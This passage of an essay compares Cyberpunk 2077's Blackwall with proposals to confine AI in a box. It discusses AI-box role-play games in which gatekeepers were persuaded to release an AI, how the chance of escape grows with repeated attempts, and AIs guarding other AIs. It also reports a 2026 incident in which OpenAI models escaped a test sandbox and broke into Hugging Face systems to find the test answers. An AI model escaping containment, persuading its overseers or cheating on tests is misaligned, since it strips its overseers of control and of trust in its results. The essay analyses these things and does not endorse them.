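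These games show that people can sometimes be persuaded to release the AI even when all they have to do is keep refusing. They are weak evidence about real AI, since the gatekeepers had little to lose and Yudkowsky has not published his conversations. But the persuaders were only human, and a superintelligent AI would presumably be more persuasive.

A box is also more likely to fail the longer it has to hold. If each escape attempt independently has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, the chance that the box survives a thousand attempts is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. A box has to be almost perfect if a single escape would be an irreversible disaster, but a much worse one may be good enough if people can deal with an escaped AI afterwards.

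### How the Blackwall differs from a box

Supporters of boxing want to confine an AI before it can do any harm. The rogue AIs of the Cyberpunk games had been loose for about two decades when NetWatch began work on the Blackwall, so the wall is more like a quarantine. Unlike the owner of a boxed AI, who knows what is in the box, NetWatch could only guess how many AIs there were and what they could do. It also could not be sure they were all on the far side, since any that had already moved into a city's network would have been on the human side when the wall went up.

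The Blackwall gives NetWatch much less control than boxing is supposed to provide. A boxed AI runs on hardware that somebody owns, so the owner can limit its computing power, watch what it does or turn it off. NetWatch controls only the boundary of the Old Net and can do none of this inside it. The AIs there can grow across a huge number of computers in whole abandoned systems, and they can learn from one another.

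In another respect, the Blackwall is stricter. A box has an official go-between because its owner wants answers from the AI, whereas NetWatch built the wall to end contact. Officially, the AIs have nobody to persuade, but people keep acting as go-betweens or making others do it, as Myers did with Songbird.

The guard is different too, since the game describes the wall itself as an AI. This could help with the usual objection to boxing, that an AI could persuade its human guard to release it, because an AI guard has no sick relative to help and can't be promised money. But if people box an AI because they can't be sure what it will do, someone has to explain why the guard is an exception. The idea of using AIs to check other AIs also appears outside fiction, in a 2022 post listed on LessWrong about several boxed AIs that evaluate one another. Nothing in the games shows an AI persuading the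 Blackwall to let it through, though it isn't clear how anyone outside the wall would know.

The biggest difference from the standard worry about AI boxing is that people start the breaches. The standard worry is that the AI will persuade a reluctant gatekeeper, but the Voodoo Boys and Maelstrom go to the Blackwall on their own initiative, hoping for power, safety or enlightenment. Myers wanted a weapon, and Arasaka wanted lost data. The Cyberpunk Wiki also lists Night Corp among the groups that illicitly tamper with rogue AIs. None of them is the wall's official keeper, so even an incorruptible NetWatch would not have stopped them from trying. The AI-box role-playing games leave this out because they have one gatekeeper and nobody else with a reason to open the box.

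### Leaks, openings and a collapse

People who say the Blackwall has failed may mean any of three things. In a leak, something gets through without anyone on the human side letting it in. In a deliberate opening, a person connects across the wall on purpose. In a collapse, the wall stops separating the two networks at all.

If Mosley is telling the truth, the attacks he mentions are leaks. Delamain would be another if it came from beyond the wall. The deliberate openings are easier to confirm because the player sees several of them. Brigitte opens a way for V, and Songbird opens one whenever she uses her powers. The wall does not collapse in Cyberpunk 2077. Even in the expansion's extra ending, set in 2079, Night City still has a working network and its usual problems.

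The case for reading the story as a failure of containment rests on the first two. The openings are also hard to prevent because some of those who benefit from them fund NetWatch. Governments and megacorporations provide most of its money, and a government and a megacorporation are behind two of the worst attempts to use what lies beyond the wall. NetWatch would find it harder to arrest the president of the NUSA than to arrest a gang.

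The player can add to the problem. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, Alt warns V about a backdoor for the AIs in the mission "Changes", after V has acquired either the weapon Erebus or the Canto cyberdeck. If V has to own one of them to hear the warning, Alt almost certainly means that item and not the Relic. V would then have brought something from beyond the wall into the city to get better equipment.

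The title of a 2024 LessWrong post asks whether catching an AI trying to escape would convince developers to slow down. The answer in the games is gloomy. NetWatch tries to hush up the attacks, so most people don't know about them, and Myers and Militech go ahead despite knowing more about the danger than almost anyone.

However, the wall still stands in 2077. RED's version of the project was unfinished in 2045, so the wall is probably about thirty years old by then. Over those years, the cities have gone from separate local networks to a society that depends on connected implants, and no rogue AI is known to have brought that society down. It makes more sense to judge a barrier like this by how much damage the escapes have done than by the stricter standard some people apply to AI boxes, under which a single escape means failure and the Blackwall failed long ago. NetWatch seems able to neutralise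 much of what gets through, and by 2077 the escapes have caused some deaths and a great deal of fear.

It is less clear that the wall deserves the credit. The cities had survived for about two decades on separate networks before it was finished, and if Alt is right, the AIs still lack the technology to act in the physical world on a large scale. So the wall may have held for thirty years without facing the attack people fear most.

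Alt's entry into Mikoshi is the most destructive thing a rogue AI does in the main game. She takes over a skyscraper, kills everyone in part of it and absorbs the stored engrams. But V and Silverhand offered to take her there, so the opening was deliberate. She doesn't bring the other AIs with her or let them in afterwards, and she goes back once she has what she wants.

Even so, someone who worries about AI boxing would recognise the scene. Hoping for a cure, V gives Alt, a very powerful AI, access to Mikoshi, which Arasaka had protected from everybody. Alt didn't need to trick V, because V was desperate. Alt seems to have chosen to limit the result, since nobody in the tower could have stopped her from doing more.

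The clearest failure of containment in the setting happened before the Blackwall was built, when Bartmoss's programs freed the military AIs from their owners. Here too, a human was responsible. Nobody could bring the AIs back under control, and everything NetWatch did afterwards was an attempt to limit the damage.

The story shows the Blackwall working fairly well against the AIs but badly against people who want to use the AIs. That supports a narrower claim than "containment fails". The games so far don't show whether the barrier would also hold against the AIs at their strongest, and later ones may not either.

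### Where the fiction misleads

The games present AIs as inhabitants of a place beyond the Blackwall. People travel there to meet them, and some come back changed. The setting's vocabulary reinforces this picture. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, people call some AIs Powers, after the angels God empowered to wage war in his name. Other AIs act like gods and treat humans as ignorant.

A real AI is a program and its data on somebody's computers, so it has no equivalent of the far side of the Blackwall. The company that owns it can run one copy in an isolated test while thousands of customers use another. The image of a wall also suggests that the danger is something ancient and uninvited that comes from outside, whereas the boxing proposal is about an AI that its makers have just built at great expense and want to use. The older tabletop books are better on this point, since their rogue AIs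 have to find a computer to run on and worry about who owns it.

The hostility of the rogue AIs is also mostly unexplained. The game's only explanation is that they mutated after the DataKrash. Their wish for a physical form explains why they try to cross the Blackwall, but not why they would hurt anyone afterwards. Delamain, for example, controls a fleet of cars and uses them to drive people around. The Cyberpunk Wiki mentions AIs whose behaviour resembles schizophrenia or megalomania, but these terms describe the behaviour without explaining it.

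The story almost completely leaves out how an AI gets its aims. An accidental AI in RED may turn out friendly or utterly alien, and nobody can predict which or do much about it afterwards. This is one of the main problems for people who work on real AI, who call it alignment. *A Cyberpunk 2077 perspective on the prediction and understanding of future technology* (Bordallo López and Álvarez Casado, 2023) describes alignment as ensuring that an AI's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values.

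The omission affects the wall's purpose. In LessWrong's account, a box may add some safety while people develop a friendly AI, so it is partly a way to give them time. The Blackwall has given people about thirty years, but nobody in Cyberpunk 2077 seems to have used them to find out why the AIs are dangerous or whether anything could change that. The closest anyone comes is NetWatch's secret talks with the great AIs in RED, but bargaining takes the other side's aims as given. A player could easily conclude that some AIs are dangerous by nature and that the only question is how strong to make the wall.

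### What the makers say about real AI

Mike Pondsmith often says that Cyberpunk is a warning, but his explanations of that warning are not about AI. Around the release of Cyberpunk 2077, he told the BBC in *Cyberpunk 2077 a 'warning' about the future* that people should see the setting as a "warning, not an aspiration". He named the power of big companies and the rise of inequality as his concerns. He was also optimistic, and thought that people get a better future only by organising for it.

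Pondsmith had been more specific about technology in a 2019 interview. VGC's *Creator explains why Cyberpunk is ‘inherently political’* reports him saying that technology takes power away from gatekeepers, since anyone with YouTube can make a show without a television network. PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk creator Mike Pondsmith says 'everything is political,' including his game* quotes him at greater length. There he wonders how to make sure the right people use powerful technology responsibly, and asks, "Do we really want corporations structuring how our lives work?"

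The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes a blog entry from around June 2020 in which Pondsmith used the warning line again, this time about the protests against racist and brutal policing in America. That October, in Culture.pl's *Cyberpunk Creator Mike Pondsmith's Exclusive Interview for Digital Cultures 2020* (2020), he gave an example of real cyberpunk. An American company had built its tractors so that the owners couldn't repair them, and farmers were buying black-market software to get around the locks. He also admitted that he had not expected the internet to become "essentially, a shopping mall".

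Pondsmith's comments fit Phantom Liberty quite well, because a president with a captive netrunner is a good example of the wrong person using a technology. None of them are about an AI escaping from anyone's control. If they are a guide to what the Blackwall means, they suggest that who gets to open it matters more than what is behind it. They are an imperfect guide, since he was speaking about the whole setting and was a consultant on the video game, not its writer.

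CD Projekt Red staff have mostly discussed real AI as a way of making games. Paweł Sasko thinks AI-driven characters have a very long way to go before they are as good as scripted ones, according to PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk's quest director says CD Projekt Red has experimented with generative AI*. Michał Nowakowski, an executive at the company, told an interviewer that he believes fully AI-generated games are coming but doubts that this is the right direction (Insider Gaming, 2026). Neither comment is about whether people can contain a dangerous AI, and the studio doesn't appear to have offered the Blackwall as a lesson about containment.

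### "Blackwall" in talk of real events

The White Hatter's *Is Our Future Internet Cyberpunk?* compares the broken-up Net, with its separate city networks, to governments' experiments with controlling the internet. The post specifically sets aside killer AI, so its comparison covers the consequences of the DataKrash but not the rogue AIs.

A much closer parallel came in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that some of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the test's answers. If "Blackwall" were a common word for a barrier around AI, this would have been the obvious time to use it.

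Hardly anybody seems to have done so. A commenter on the Privacy Guides forum wrote, "Cyberpunks Blackwall has been breached!" The same thread includes comparisons to *Jurassic Park*, the DC Comics android Amazo, and Skynet, the military AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7 Chicago, also compared the incident to Skynet. Even Shepard (2026), writing for the games site Kotaku in *OpenAI And Hugging Face Confirm An AI System Went Rogue*, did not mention the Blackwall, though the article used a picture credited to CD Projekt Red and quoted Pondsmith's line about a warning.

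The comparison is not very good. OpenAI had confined its own models for a test, which is much closer to boxing than to sealing off a lost region of the Net. Cheating on a test is also a small motive compared with those in the games, where the AIs want bodies and the humans want power or eternal life.

The Blackwall has no documented influence on AI safety research. Academic work on the game is the most likely place to find any, and Bordallo López and Álvarez Casado, two researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland, compare the game's technology with real technology in detail. They cover prosthetic limbs, brain implants, smart mirrors and self-driving cars, and mention alignment in passing, but they don't discuss the Blackwall. They even describe the game's world as unwaveringly dedicated to digital security, although Mosley's experience suggests otherwise. Among the discussions they say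 the game has sparked, they cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a well-known book about the risks of advanced AI that came out in 2014, six years before the game.

Influence in the other direction is possible but equally undocumented. A 2008 post by Yudkowsky about AIs and gatekeepers, listed on LessWrong, predates the Blackwall's first known appearance by more than a decade, so the writers could have come across the idea. They could also have based the Blackwall only on Gibson's Turing police and the practical problem of what to do with a ruined Net.
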